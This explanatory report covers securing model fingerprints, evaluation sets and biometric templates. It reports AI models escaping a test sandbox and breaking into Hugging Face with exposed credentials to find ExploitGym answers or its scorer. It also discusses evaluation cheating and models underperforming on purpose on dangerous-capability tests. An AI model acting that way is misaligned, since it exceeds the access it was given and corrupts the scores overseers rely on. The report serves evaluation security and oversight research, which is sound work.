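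*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a way to prove who had a fingerprint first. Before releasing the model, the owner hashes the fingerprint together with a random number and deposits the result with a service that records the date. The hash reveals nothing about the questions in the fingerprint. In a dispute, the owner reveals the fingerprint and the random number, and a judge checks that they produce the deposited hash. After the deposit, the owner can't change the questions or search for a set that happens to fit somebody else's model. If the fingerprint leaks after the deposit, the owner can no longer rely on it to detect copies but can still prove who had it first.

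A registration date doesn't settle every dispute, because a dishonest claimant can register too. *FIT-Print* (2025) considers a developer who registers prompts that tend to draw the same response from many independently built models, which gives a false claim a genuine timestamp. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, show that common schemes for proving ownership allow such claims against models that nobody stole. In their analysis, preventing these claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead one model that also mislead others. Researchers have worked on that problem for years without finding a general solution.

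The problem is worst for fingerprints that only record traits a model already has. *iSeal* (2025) points out that anyone with a copy of the model can record such traits and claim to be its author, because nothing connects the traits to one person. To prevent this, it proposes training a secret into the model, as Chain & Hash does, and letting the judge choose the questions.

The published schemes offer fairly good protection against forgery if the owner trains the fingerprint into the model, derives the replies from a hash and registers it all before release. An owner who skips registration depends entirely on keeping the list secret. A check for substitution or drift doesn't have this problem, because passing it doesn't give anyone ownership.

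### Stored answers as training material

The third risk of exposure, unrelated to passing a check, is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A baseline can be used this way because it is a collection of outputs. If an overseer stores ten 500-token responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the baseline contains 5 million tokens of output. Published checks store far less.

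| Baseline | What the auditor stores | Text from the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 5 prompts, 50 one-word answers each | About 250 words |
| Fang and colleagues | 105 to 681 questions, one number each | A few thousand tokens at most |
| *Model Equality Testing*, main experiments | 25 prompts, 10 answers each, up to 50 tokens | 12,500 tokens |
| The overseer in the example | 1,000 prompts, 10 answers each, 500 tokens | 5,000,000 tokens |

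A few hundred numbers or single words are too little data to train a useful general model. The larger baseline, with a thousand prompts, could be more useful for training. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model trained on 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with reasoning written out by one of Google's models. The open model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 percent. Other distilled models used far more data. Stanford's Alpaca (2023), an early and influential one, learned from 52,000 short examples generated by an OpenAI model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples.

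The choice of examples seems to have mattered a lot. The team picked the 1,000 from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and training on them gave a score of 50 percent. Training on 1,000 random examples from the pool gave only 37 percent, though the test had 30 problems, so the gap is four answers and could partly be luck. Training on all 59,000 gave 53 percent, hardly better than the chosen 1,000. The base model was already strong, so the examples probably taught it to use knowledge it had and added little that was new.

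The number of stored tokens is a poor measure of the risk. Five million tokens of Wikipedia continuations would be nearly worthless to a rival developer, while a thousand complete solutions to hard problems could be worth stealing. A model also usually learns less from training on ten answers to one question than on one answer to each of ten questions.

The value of a stolen baseline also depends on whether the thief could buy the same outputs. In March 2026, Fang and colleagues recorded a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the most expensive models. At that price, all 5 million tokens would cost $125, and few people would break into an overseer's database to save that much. A baseline becomes worth protecting as training material when it contains material that is not for sale, such as answers from an unreleased model, reasoning that the public service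 hides, or responses recorded with the safeguards off. An institute that tests models before release could easily hold all of these.

The largest known accusations of distillation concern ordinary access on a huge scale, not stolen baselines. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests. One billion tokens is 200 times the overseer's 5 million. The agencies also list extracting models' step-by-step reasoning among the companies' more advanced tactics, which fits the idea that distillers want reasoning most.

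It is harder to establish how much of the companies' progress this explains. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", though they accept that it is a legitimate technique in research. A count of extracted tokens doesn't show how much a model improved by training on them. Whatever the answer, a company that can collect billions of tokens through ordinary accounts has little use for a stolen baseline, unless the baseline contains something it can't get through those accounts.

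### Do the prompts have to be secret?

An auditor can avoid much of this by drawing ordinary questions afresh for each audit instead of keeping a list of special prompts. An attacker then can't steal the prompts beforehand or recognize them by anything distinctive. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* takes this approach, using prompts from a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The auditor sends each prompt once to the service and 100 times to a trusted local copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by how predictable its words are to the local model. If the service runs the same model, its answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so a cluster at one end indicates that something is different.

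Each audit sends the service only 100 ordinary requests, but the auditor also has to generate 10,000 answers locally, which requires the model's weights. That rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT unless the developer cooperates. The test also misses subtle changes. The researchers varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all and averaged the detection rate across those shares. The average was 86 to 90 percent for hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safeguards, 39 to 64 percent for heavy quantization, and only 5 to 13 percent for mild quantization. For two of the three models, the rate for mild quantization was no better than the false alarm rate. The researchers had not tried the test against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

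For closed models, the nearest equivalent is to write new questions often. Fang and colleagues generated 3,696 questions for six leading models for $7.07, a little over a dollar per model. Each audit then cost at most $0.67, with GPT-6 Astra the most expensive. Their questions look like ordinary trivia, and even after they changed the wording and format, the method caught every substitution they tried. The auditor has to keep each new set private only until the audit is over, which may be hours instead of years.

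Both approaches need the genuine model to be available at the time of the audit. Someone checking a reseller against the official service can easily meet this requirement, but an overseer who wants to know whether a developer is still running the version they approved last year may not be able to. If the developer has withdrawn that version, nobody can ask it new questions, and the stored answers may be the only record of how it behaved. The overseer could keep a copy of the model itself, but that would be far more valuable to a thief than any list of answers.

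## What is lost when a held-out test set leaks?

A held-out evaluation set is a collection of test questions and answers that its makers keep from developers and out of training data. Testing a model on it produces a score, whereas checking a voice or a model's identity produces a yes or no. A developer may advertise the score, and an overseer may use it to decide whether the model is safe to release.

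A leaked test set can stop measuring ability, because the model can recall answers it would otherwise have had to work out. If the test is about weapons or hacking, the answers may also be dangerous in themselves, even if nobody runs the test again.

### How far a leak moves the score

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data, or somewhere the model can look them up. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model can answer 40 percent of questions like these without having seen them. Then 50 of the test questions leak into its training data, and it now answers those correctly 95 percent of the time. On average it gets 47.5 of the leaked questions and 60 of the other 150 right, for a total of 107.5 out of 200, or about 54 percent.

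The general formula is

observed score = a + f × (m − a)

where a is the model's true ability, f is the share of questions that leaked, and m is its score on the leaked ones. Here that gives 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.5375.

Weaker models gain more from a leak. A model with a true ability of 80 percent would gain about 4 points from the same 50 questions. If both models had seen them, a real gap of 40 points would therefore shrink to 30. If only the weaker model had seen them, it would overtake a model that scored 50 percent without seeing them.

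Error bars don't show this. A 40 percent score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but that covers only the chance variation in which questions the test includes. The leak moves the score by four times as much and barely changes the error bar.

A tester who knew which questions had leaked could drop them. Otherwise, the tester can keep some questions from everyone and compare the model's score on those with its score on the rest. The 50 FrontierMath problems that OpenAI doesn't have can be used this way. But a small holdout can reveal only large score inflation. If a developer has seen 250 questions and the tester has kept back 50, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 7.6 points at this level of ability. The gap must reach about 15 points for the tester to be fairly confident that it isn't luck, so 14 points of inflation would probably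 go unproven.

### Scores that come out too low

A developer may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, because a high score can bring restrictions or delay a release. The same formula applies, but m is now lower than a.

Suppose an overseer restricts any model that scores above 35 percent, and the model in the example would score 40 percent without a leak. If it recognizes 50 of the questions and deliberately gets only 10 percent of those right, its total drops to 32.5 percent and it avoids the restriction. On multiple-choice questions with four options, 10 percent would look suspicious because random guessing averages 25 percent. A model could make its cheating less obvious by scoring 25 percent on the questions it recognized, but it would have to recognize 100 of them to bring its total down to 32.5 percent.

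A developer could produce this result deliberately by training the model to fail the leaked questions. It could also happen unintentionally, because developers train models to refuse hazardous requests. If leaked test questions end up among the training examples, the model may learn to refuse those questions while still answering similar ones that aren't on the test.

The model might also underperform without the developer intending it, if it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Axios' *Scoop*, a report on an OpenAI security incident, notes that researchers have found that leading models appear to recognize when someone is evaluating them. The style of a question may be enough for a model to recognize a test, so keeping the questions secret is only a partial defense. But a model that knows the exact questions can fail only those and remain fully capable everywhere else, which makes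 the underperformance much harder to notice.

An inflated mathematics score misleads customers and investors, but a deflated score on a test of weapons capabilities is much worse because it could lead an overseer to approve a dangerous model.

### The GPQA mistake

In July 2026, a developer documented in unusual detail a case of contamination involving GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its best-known part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions. Researchers already had access to GPQA, so nobody had to steal it.

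The model was Soofi S, an open model for German and English that a consortium of German research institutes and companies released on July 13. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the team wanted the training data to include rephrased practice questions from 25 standard tests. Many tests come with a separate set of practice questions, labeled "train". GPQA has no such set, and all of its real test questions carry that label by default on Hugging Face, the website that hosts them. The team's software selected questions by label, so it included the real test questions. Rephrased versions of them ended up in the training data in English and machine-translated German.

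During the later part of training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, or from 64 correct answers to 86, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. Scores on other tests were also rising, including one coding test by 18.3 points, so the team saw nothing unusual. People outside the project found the test questions in the published training data shortly after the release.

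It isn't clear how many of the 22 extra correct answers came from the leak, but Soofi S can be compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S at first appeared to beat Nvidia's model by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-STEM, a science and mathematics test that the mistake didn't affect, it led by only 1.1 points. This suggests that the leak accounted for much of the GPQA lead, although the two tests don't measure quite the same thing.

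Soofi S still got more than half of GPQA Diamond wrong, so the 95 percent in the worked example is close to a worst case. The model had seen only rephrased questions, in a practice set that made up about 0.05 percent of the data for that stage of training. Such weak exposure inflates a score less than memorization but is harder to notice. Droste and colleagues write that they couldn't have told it apart from real progress from the scores.

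The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated every model's average, and the ranking of the models it had compared didn't change. It found the same mistake with three other tests, none of which it had used to evaluate the model. It now checks every source against a list of genuine training sets, which addresses the cause. It also searches its training data for runs of words that appear in test questions. This search would have been weak against this leak, because a rephrased question may share few long runs of words with the original, and a German translation shares almost none.

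Project members told The Decoder that the episode shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the mistake only because the data were public. They have a point, but most developers don't publish their training data, so a similar mistake elsewhere could easily go undiscovered. A private test offers another way to check. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, tested Soofi S on questions it had kept private, and the results supported the published ones, though an unaffiliated tester would have been more convincing.

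### Does secrecy keep a test useful?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared 60 tests of language models and found no meaningful difference in how long private and public ones stayed useful. Their paper, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, advises test makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

The study is about saturation, which means that a test no longer separates the best models. The researchers take the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores and divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, R. They then compute

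saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are identical, and approaches 0 as the gap grows larger than the noise. Of the 60 tests, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation.

Suppose the best model scores 90 percent on a 200-question test and the fifth-best scores 85 percent. The researchers treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. The 200 questions then count as about 14, which gives a saturation index of 0.85, and the test is labeled highly saturated. Counting all 200 questions would give an index of 0.10. This choice has little effect on how tests rank by saturation, but when the researchers counted every question, only 18 percent of the tests stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

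The evidence on secrecy is weak because only four of the 60 tests were private. Even if secrecy halved the share of saturated tests, from 48 to 24 percent, two or more of four private tests would still be saturated about a quarter of the time by chance, so a sample this small could easily miss a large benefit.

Even with more private tests, the comparison couldn't show whether secrecy keeps scores accurate. A private test can saturate because all the best models have learned to do its tasks, in which case their high scores are accurate. Akhtar and colleagues make this point themselves and treat saturation as neither good nor bad.

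A leak can even make a test look less saturated. If five models all score 40 percent on a 200-question test, the saturation index is 1. If one of them then trains on 50 leaked questions and scores 54 percent, the index drops to 0.58. The test now seems better at telling the models apart, but the gap in scores doesn't reflect a real difference in ability.

The study gives some reason to think that developers will get better at a familiar kind of question even if the test stays secret. The researchers suggest that repeated work toward a fixed format brings scores closer together even without a leak, though their data can't establish the cause. Among tests more than five years old, 54.5 percent were saturated, compared with 42.9 percent of those released in the past two years, but this trend was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions tended to be less saturated, as did tests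 written by experts when compared with others of similar age. A test maker who wants a test to last should therefore write many hard questions and replace them regularly. The questions should also be kept secret, but to keep the scores accurate rather than to make the test last.

### Models that went looking for the answers

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the test as 898 problems built from real software flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

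OpenAI (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had weakened their usual refusals to measure the most they could do. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found a way out of the test environment and reached Hugging Face, which hosts GPQA.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 9 | First action by the models that Hugging Face could later recover |
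| July 11 | The models enter Hugging Face's systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent, without knowing whose it was |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face wrote that the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related project, but Hugging Face did not describe every file as a confirmed answer.

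Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intrusion went well beyond those datasets. The agents also reached login credentials, an internal database, the computer clusters that run Hugging Face's services, and a few source code repositories. OpenAI's first announcement said the solutions came from Hugging Face's production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, Hugging Face later established that the agent never reached its main production database and found the five datasets in a separate internal database. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

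Axios reports that the agent also accessed a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing provider. An unnamed source told Axios that this system was connected to CyberGym. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI found that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident.

Both companies described the break-in as a search for answers. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the solutions instead of solving the problems. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, to assess the models' behavior. Their investigation, as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, found that the agents were trying mainly to understand how ExploitGym's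 automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answer keys.

Whether the agents were after the solutions or the scorer affects what testers should protect. Encrypting the answer file would have stopped agents looking for solutions, but it might not have stopped agents looking for the scorer, because someone who knows how a scorer works may be able to get a passing score without a real solution. Testers therefore need to guard the scoring software as carefully as the answers.

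ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation, yet the datasets accessed included some that seem to contain their solutions. A tester has to consider every place that holds a copy of the answers, and the possibility that the model being tested will try to take them. This behavior isn't limited to two models. According to Axios, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time on its cybersecurity evaluations.

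The effect on later scores depends on what happens to the stolen material. Looking up a solution during a test spoils that run but doesn't change the model. The next version would have an unfair advantage only if the developer trained it on records containing the solutions, or if the solutions spread to other training data. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

### When the answers themselves are dangerous

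A leaked mathematics test can mislead people about a model, but a leaked test of knowledge about biological weapons might also help someone make one, even if most of its facts are already in published papers. To write a good test, specialists pick the important facts out of a huge literature, check the answers, and leave out whatever is easy to look up, since easy questions don't separate strong models from weak ones. Together, the questions and answers form a short, reliable guide to the parts that an amateur would find hardest.

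If a model trains on a leaked weapons test, its score will overstate its general ability. The overseer still can't dismiss the high score as mere contamination, because the model has learned those answers and may give them to a user.

In cybersecurity, an answer can be a working tool. ExploitGym tests whether models can write code that exploits known flaws, so a correct solution shows how to attack any computer that still has the flaw. The leaked solution becomes less useful as people install fixes. Biological knowledge has no equivalent of a software update, so a leaked answer about a pathogen can stay dangerous for decades.

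Some test makers deal with this by removing sensitive material before publication. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which ask about knowledge that is related to weapons but not especially dangerous itself. Anyone can use the test and check its questions, but it measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. A model could do well on the published questions and still lack the knowledge that would matter most to an attacker, or do poorly despite having it.

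Other test makers keep their questions private. Götting and colleagues (2025) did not publicly release the full *Virology Capabilities Test*, which has 322 questions about solving problems in laboratory work with viruses. This let them ask more realistic questions, but it gives outsiders less chance to find mistakes. Mistakes do occur, as they did in FrontierMath, and a flawed question in a weapons test could make a dangerous model look harmless.

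Publishing the questions and protecting only the answers, for example by storing them as hashes, may still reveal too much. The answer key to a four-option multiple-choice test contains at most two bits per question, so the complete key to a test the size of WMDP would fit in about 920 bytes. Nearly all the information in the file is in the questions and their options. A question about why a particular laboratory step fails reveals that the step is important and that people get it wrong, and the options narrow down the reasons. Someone with moderate expertise could work out many of the answers from there.

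A tester could try to hide the sensitive questions among harmless ones. With 100 real questions in a list of 10,000, a reader would not immediately know which ones mattered. But the test would cost about a hundred times as much to run, and an expert or a capable AI model could probably sort the list. Some questions also reveal dangerous information to anyone who reads them, even in a long list.

For the most sensitive material, the tester has to hide the questions as well as the answers. A developer can read whatever reaches its own servers, so the tester has to run the model on a machine the developer can't inspect, or find an arrangement that hides the test from the developer and the model itself from the tester.

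## What should a protected reference guarantee?

Template protection means storing a biometric template in a form that a bank can compare with a caller's voice but is of little use to a thief. The usual requirements are irreversibility, unlinkability and renewability, as defined in the international standard ISO/IEC 24745, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Biometric information protection* (2022). Ordinary encryption doesn't qualify, because the bank has to decrypt the template before comparing it.

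### What each property means for the customer

Irreversibility means that nobody can use the protected template to learn anything about the original voice data. Without this guarantee, a thief who copies the bank's file can recover a customer's embedding, turn it into speech, and try to pass as her anywhere that uses her voice to verify her. A partial failure can also harm her. *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* (Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2021) notes that the features face recognition systems use can reveal a person's gender, race and age.

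No scheme can be literally irreversible against a thief who can run the comparison himself, because he learns at least whether each voice he tries matches. The companion testing standard, ISO/IEC 30136, *Information technology — Performance testing of biometric template protection schemes* (2018), is more realistic because it defines measures of how hard it is to recreate the original data.

Unlinkability means that nobody can tell that two protected templates belong to the same person. If it fails, an employer with voice templates of its staff could compare them with templates leaked from an addiction helpline to find out which employees had called. The employer wouldn't need to recover anyone's voice, so making the templates irreversible wouldn't prevent this.

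Renewability means that the bank can replace a stolen template with a new one made from the same voice, and that nobody can link the two. Gomez-Barrero (2025), in *ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes*, describes it as the same idea as unlinkability, applied over time instead of across companies. Without renewability, a customer whose template leaks has to give up voice verification or stay exposed. Replacing the template still doesn't protect her from a thief who has a recording of her voice.

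A bank could meet all three requirements by storing random noise, but it could not then recognize its customers. Gomez-Barrero therefore adds that protection must preserve accuracy, speed and template size. A customer would notice if lower accuracy made the bank refuse her more often, but she might never notice if it made it easier for strangers to get in.

The properties can also conflict with a system's purpose. An aid agency may want to know whether someone has enrolled twice to collect double rations, but if it transforms every enrollment with a different key, one person's two templates appear to belong to different people. In *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) therefore tried a single key for the whole database. They found three ways of choosing one that left the templates resistant to the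 strongest attack they knew. A single key lets the agency find duplicates, but it also lets anyone who steals the database look for them.

### Putting numbers on the properties

Accuracy is the easiest to measure. The tester runs the system with and without protection and reports the difference in its error rates. If the bank refuses 2 percent of genuine callers without protection and 5 percent with it, at the same false match rate, protection makes it refuse three more genuine callers in every hundred.

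The 2018 standard allows irreversibility and unlinkability to be shown by either theory or experiment. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, but only if its assumptions are true. An experiment measures how often a particular attack works but gives little information about others. Gomez-Barrero warns that the common assumption that biometric data are uniformly random is false. Neighboring bits of a template tend to be correlated, so a 1,000-bit template can be much easier to guess than a random key of the same length. As of April 2025, she knew of no general method for measuring irreversibility that accounts for this.

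Unlinkability does have a general measure. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2023), in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*, start by enrolling the same people in several simulated databases, each with its own key. Software then compares templates from different databases and gives each pair a linkage score, s. The tester works out how much more common each score is among pairs from one person than among pairs from two people:

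LR(s) = p(s | same person) / p(s | different people)

The linkability at that score is

D(s) = 2 × LR(s) × ω / (1 + LR(s) × ω) − 1

where ω is the odds, before seeing the score, that a pair comes from one person. D(s) is the probability that the two templates belong to the same person minus the probability that they don't. If it comes out negative, the tester counts it as 0. The measure for the whole system is the average of D(s) over the scores that same-person pairs get:

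D_sys = ∫ p(s | same person) × D(s) ds

Both numbers run from 0, where the scores don't help to link anyone, to 1, where they link templates almost with certainty. Here is an example with only three possible scores and even odds, so ω = 1:

| Linkage score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | LR(s) | D(s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0 |
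| High | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |

After a high score, the templates have a 75 percent chance of belonging to one person and a 25 percent chance of belonging to different people, so D(s) is 0.5. Since 60 percent of same-person pairs get a high score, D_sys is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Gomez-Barrero and colleagues advise testers to use the real odds if they know them and otherwise to assume even odds, which the researchers call the worst case. This choice can change the result completely. Suppose the employer takes one employee's template and looks for its match among 1,000 people in the helpline's file. Only one of the 1,000 pairs is a true match, so ω is 1/999 and D(s) is 0 for every score in the table. But keeping only the high scores still cuts the list to about 200 people, with a 60 percent chance that the employee is among them, and knowing her age and town might then be enough to identify her.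 A published zero is therefore much more reassuring if the tester assumed even odds.

The result also depends on the linking software. Gomez-Barrero points out that a scheme that resists one way of scoring pairs may not resist another. Still, the measure can expose mistakes. In one of her examples, D_sys was 0.02 with properly chosen keys and 0.45 with badly chosen ones. The revised testing standard will include the measure, and a draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), was open for public comment until August 20.

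### What does the attacker have?

Suppose a bank protects the template (2, 1, 2) by adding three random numbers, (500, −300, 100), and keeps those numbers only on the customer's phone. The bank stores the sum, (502, −299, 102). When the customer calls with a cold, her phone adds the same numbers to her new embedding, (2, 2, 1), and sends (502, −298, 101). The bank measures the distance between the two lists it now has (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The distance is about 1.4, the same as between the template and the new embedding, so the comparison still works.

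Whether this template can be reversed depends on what the thief has stolen. If he has only the bank's file, he learns almost nothing, even if he knows exactly how the method works, because a different voice with different random numbers could have given the same sum. If he also has the phone, he can subtract the random numbers and recover her template exactly. A vendor's claim that the scheme is "irreversible" is therefore useful to the bank only if it specifies what the thief is assumed to have.

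Accuracy figures have the same problem. A stranger with the embedding (1, −2, 2) who calls from the customer's phone is at a distance of about 3.2. If he calls from his own phone, which has different random numbers, the distance will probably be in the hundreds. A tester who gives every stranger his own random numbers will therefore measure a false match rate near zero, no matter how bad the voice recognition is. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel suspect this largely explains why two face recognition schemes had no reported false matches.

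Under the 2018 standard, testers therefore state a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows and can do. In Gomez-Barrero's summary, the weakest attacker has protected templates and can use the system but doesn't know how it works. A stronger one also has a large collection of other people's biometric data and a similar system to practice on. The strongest knows the whole design and the statistics of the enrolled data. For this attacker, the tester must also say whether the secret keys are safe. If they aren't, the model is called full disclosure.

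*IDFace* (2025), a scheme for searching encrypted face templates, states its guarantee clearly. Its templates are irreversible and unlinkable for an attacker who copies the encrypted database but doesn't have the secret key, which might be kept in tamperproof hardware. An attacker with the key can fully decrypt templates of this kind, as Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel point out. Keeping the key safe may not be enough if the attacker can query the running system. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) reports an attack that recovered encrypted templates almost perfectly using only the system's accept and reject decisions.

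Full disclosure is the natural assumption when the templates and the keys are stored in the same place. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) adopts it for aid workers who carry the enrollment database on cheap smartphones and may have no connection to a server. Someone who steals such a phone can get the templates, the software and all the secrets at once.

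### The limit set by false matches

A thief who can test voices against a stolen template doesn't need to reverse it. He can try other people's voices until one matches. If the false match rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n voices matches is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, the highest rate NIST allows, the chance that at least one of 10,000 voices matches is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. The figure of 13 bits comes from comparing this with guessing a random key. A key of b bits takes up to 2^b tries, and 10,000 is about 2^13.3.

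Durbet and Lafourcade (2024) state the limit in general form in *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security*. An attacker needs 1/p tries on average to match a particular person, and has an even chance of success after about 0.69/p tries. The table shows how long this takes at a tenth of a second per try, as with a slow password hash.

| False match rate | Tries for an even chance | Time needed | Approximate bits |
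| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 69 seconds | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 12 minutes | 13 |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 | 19 hours | 20 |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 80 days | 27 |

The best biometric systems in NIST's tests have reached a false match rate of 1 in 100 million or lower, according to Durbet and Lafourcade. A rate of 1 in 100 million corresponds to about 27 bits of security, while cryptographers now expect at least 128. No known biometric system comes near 128 bits, and nobody could confirm that level by testing. Comparing every person on Earth with every other would give about 3 × 10^19 comparisons, enough to demonstrate only about 65 bits.

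A longer key doesn't raise the limit. *A Symmetric Keyring Encryption Scheme for Biometric Cryptosystems* (2018) describes a design in which guessing the secret directly would take up to 2^160 tries, but acknowledges that an attacker who exploits false matches can ignore the secret's size. In some designs, a single false match also reveals the original biometric data. *Attacks and Countermeasures in Fingerprint Based Biometric Cryptosystems* (2013) examines one that releases both its key and the stored fingerprint template to any finger that matches.

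The thief's job is easier if he doesn't need to match a particular customer. With 10,000 customers in the file, one voice has about a 63 percent chance of matching at least one of them. He still has to make up to 10,000 comparisons, but he needs only one recording.

These figures are the most security a bank can hope for, because a thief with a master voice needs fewer tries than one who picks voices at random. The solution is to stop the thief from testing voices at all. In the phone example, a thief who has only the bank's file can't check a guess because he doesn't know which random numbers to add. He can check guesses if he also gets those numbers.

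### How often do researchers test these guarantees?

In 2021, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel surveyed 42 publications on protecting face templates and found that few tested irreversibility or unlinkability by experiment. Most argued for irreversibility in theory, often by counting how many guesses it would take to find a key or a code. Only three reported trying to turn protected templates back into the originals. One of these broke the scheme it examined, and the other two were about PolyProtect, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel's own method. Nine of the 42 tested unlinkability by experiment.

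Some of the tests researchers ran were too easy. In several, the attacker used faces from a different collection than the enrolled ones, so his failure was unsurprising, according to the survey. Outsiders would also have struggled to check the results, because only seven of the publications linked to public code for reproducing them.

In *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, one of the best recent studies, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) attacked their own scheme again, assuming an attacker who knows everything. PolyProtect combines the numbers in a face embedding using a secret formula. The original evaluation had tried to undo this with software that searched for an embedding at the right distance. Searching by angle worked better, so the first evaluation had made the scheme look safer than it was.

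Their remedy is to pick a random key, attack the resulting template, and pick another key if the attack succeeds. This made the templates much harder to reverse, but it selects keys that resist one known attack, and a different attack might succeed. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that their "worst-case" attacker is the strongest anyone has found so far. They have published their code, so others can look for a stronger one.

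Other recent papers still rely on weak tests. *From Classification to Consistent Templates* (2026) supports its theoretical limits partly with a random search that found no match within a fixed number of guesses. That check is useful, but a sensible attacker wouldn't guess at random. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) argues from its design that its system meets the goals of 24745. The system stores 128 bits per face. In a test on 55 people, with the threshold set to admit 1 stranger in 1,000, it recognized the right person only 65.5 percent of the time. If a thief got a template off the card and could test faces against it at that threshold, the template would provide only about ten bits of protection, because about 1 face in 1,000 would match.

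## How do biometric protection schemes work, and where have they failed?

Biometric protection schemes fall into three main families. Cancelable biometrics distort the template and compare only distorted versions. Biometric cryptosystems use a noisy trait to recover an exact key, which a bank can check against a hash as it would a password. In learned protection, a neural network produces the protected template. Comparing templates while they stay encrypted is a separate approach. The guarantees usually depend on a second secret staying safe or on biometric data being random, and most published failures happened because one of those assumptions was false.

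### Cancelable biometrics

The first cancelable schemes, from IBM, rearranged blocks of a fingerprint or folded its surface so that several points landed on the same spot. If someone stole the result, the operator could change the pattern of blocks or folds and issue a new template. But the distortion made matching much less accurate. Rathgeb and Uhl report that in a test on 188 people, the system rejected about 35 percent of genuine attempts with rearranged blocks and about 15 percent with folding. They also cite later attacks on both methods. For schemes that warp face images, Rathgeb and colleagues report that today's face recognition networks can recognize faces despite some of the warping meant to hide them.

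BioHashing, a popular later scheme, gives each customer a secret, such as a number stored on a card or phone. Software uses the secret to generate random directions at right angles to one another. For each direction, it multiplies the embedding and the direction entry by entry, adds up the products, and records a 1 if the total is above a threshold and a 0 otherwise. The bank stores only these bits and later counts how many match the bits from a new call.

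Suppose the customer's secret gives the directions (2, −1, 2), (−2, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, 2), and the threshold is zero. Her template (2, 1, 2) gives totals of 7, −4 and 4, so the bank stores 101. When she calls with a cold, her embedding is (2, 2, 1), the totals are 4, −7 and 4, and the bits are 101 again. If the file leaks, the bank gives her a new secret, which produces new directions and bits.

Early papers on BioHashing reported equal error rates of zero. The testers had given each impostor his own secret, as in the phone example, so only about half his bits matched the customer's. For two embeddings under the same random directions, the chance that any one bit agrees is

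1 − (angle between the embeddings in degrees) / 180

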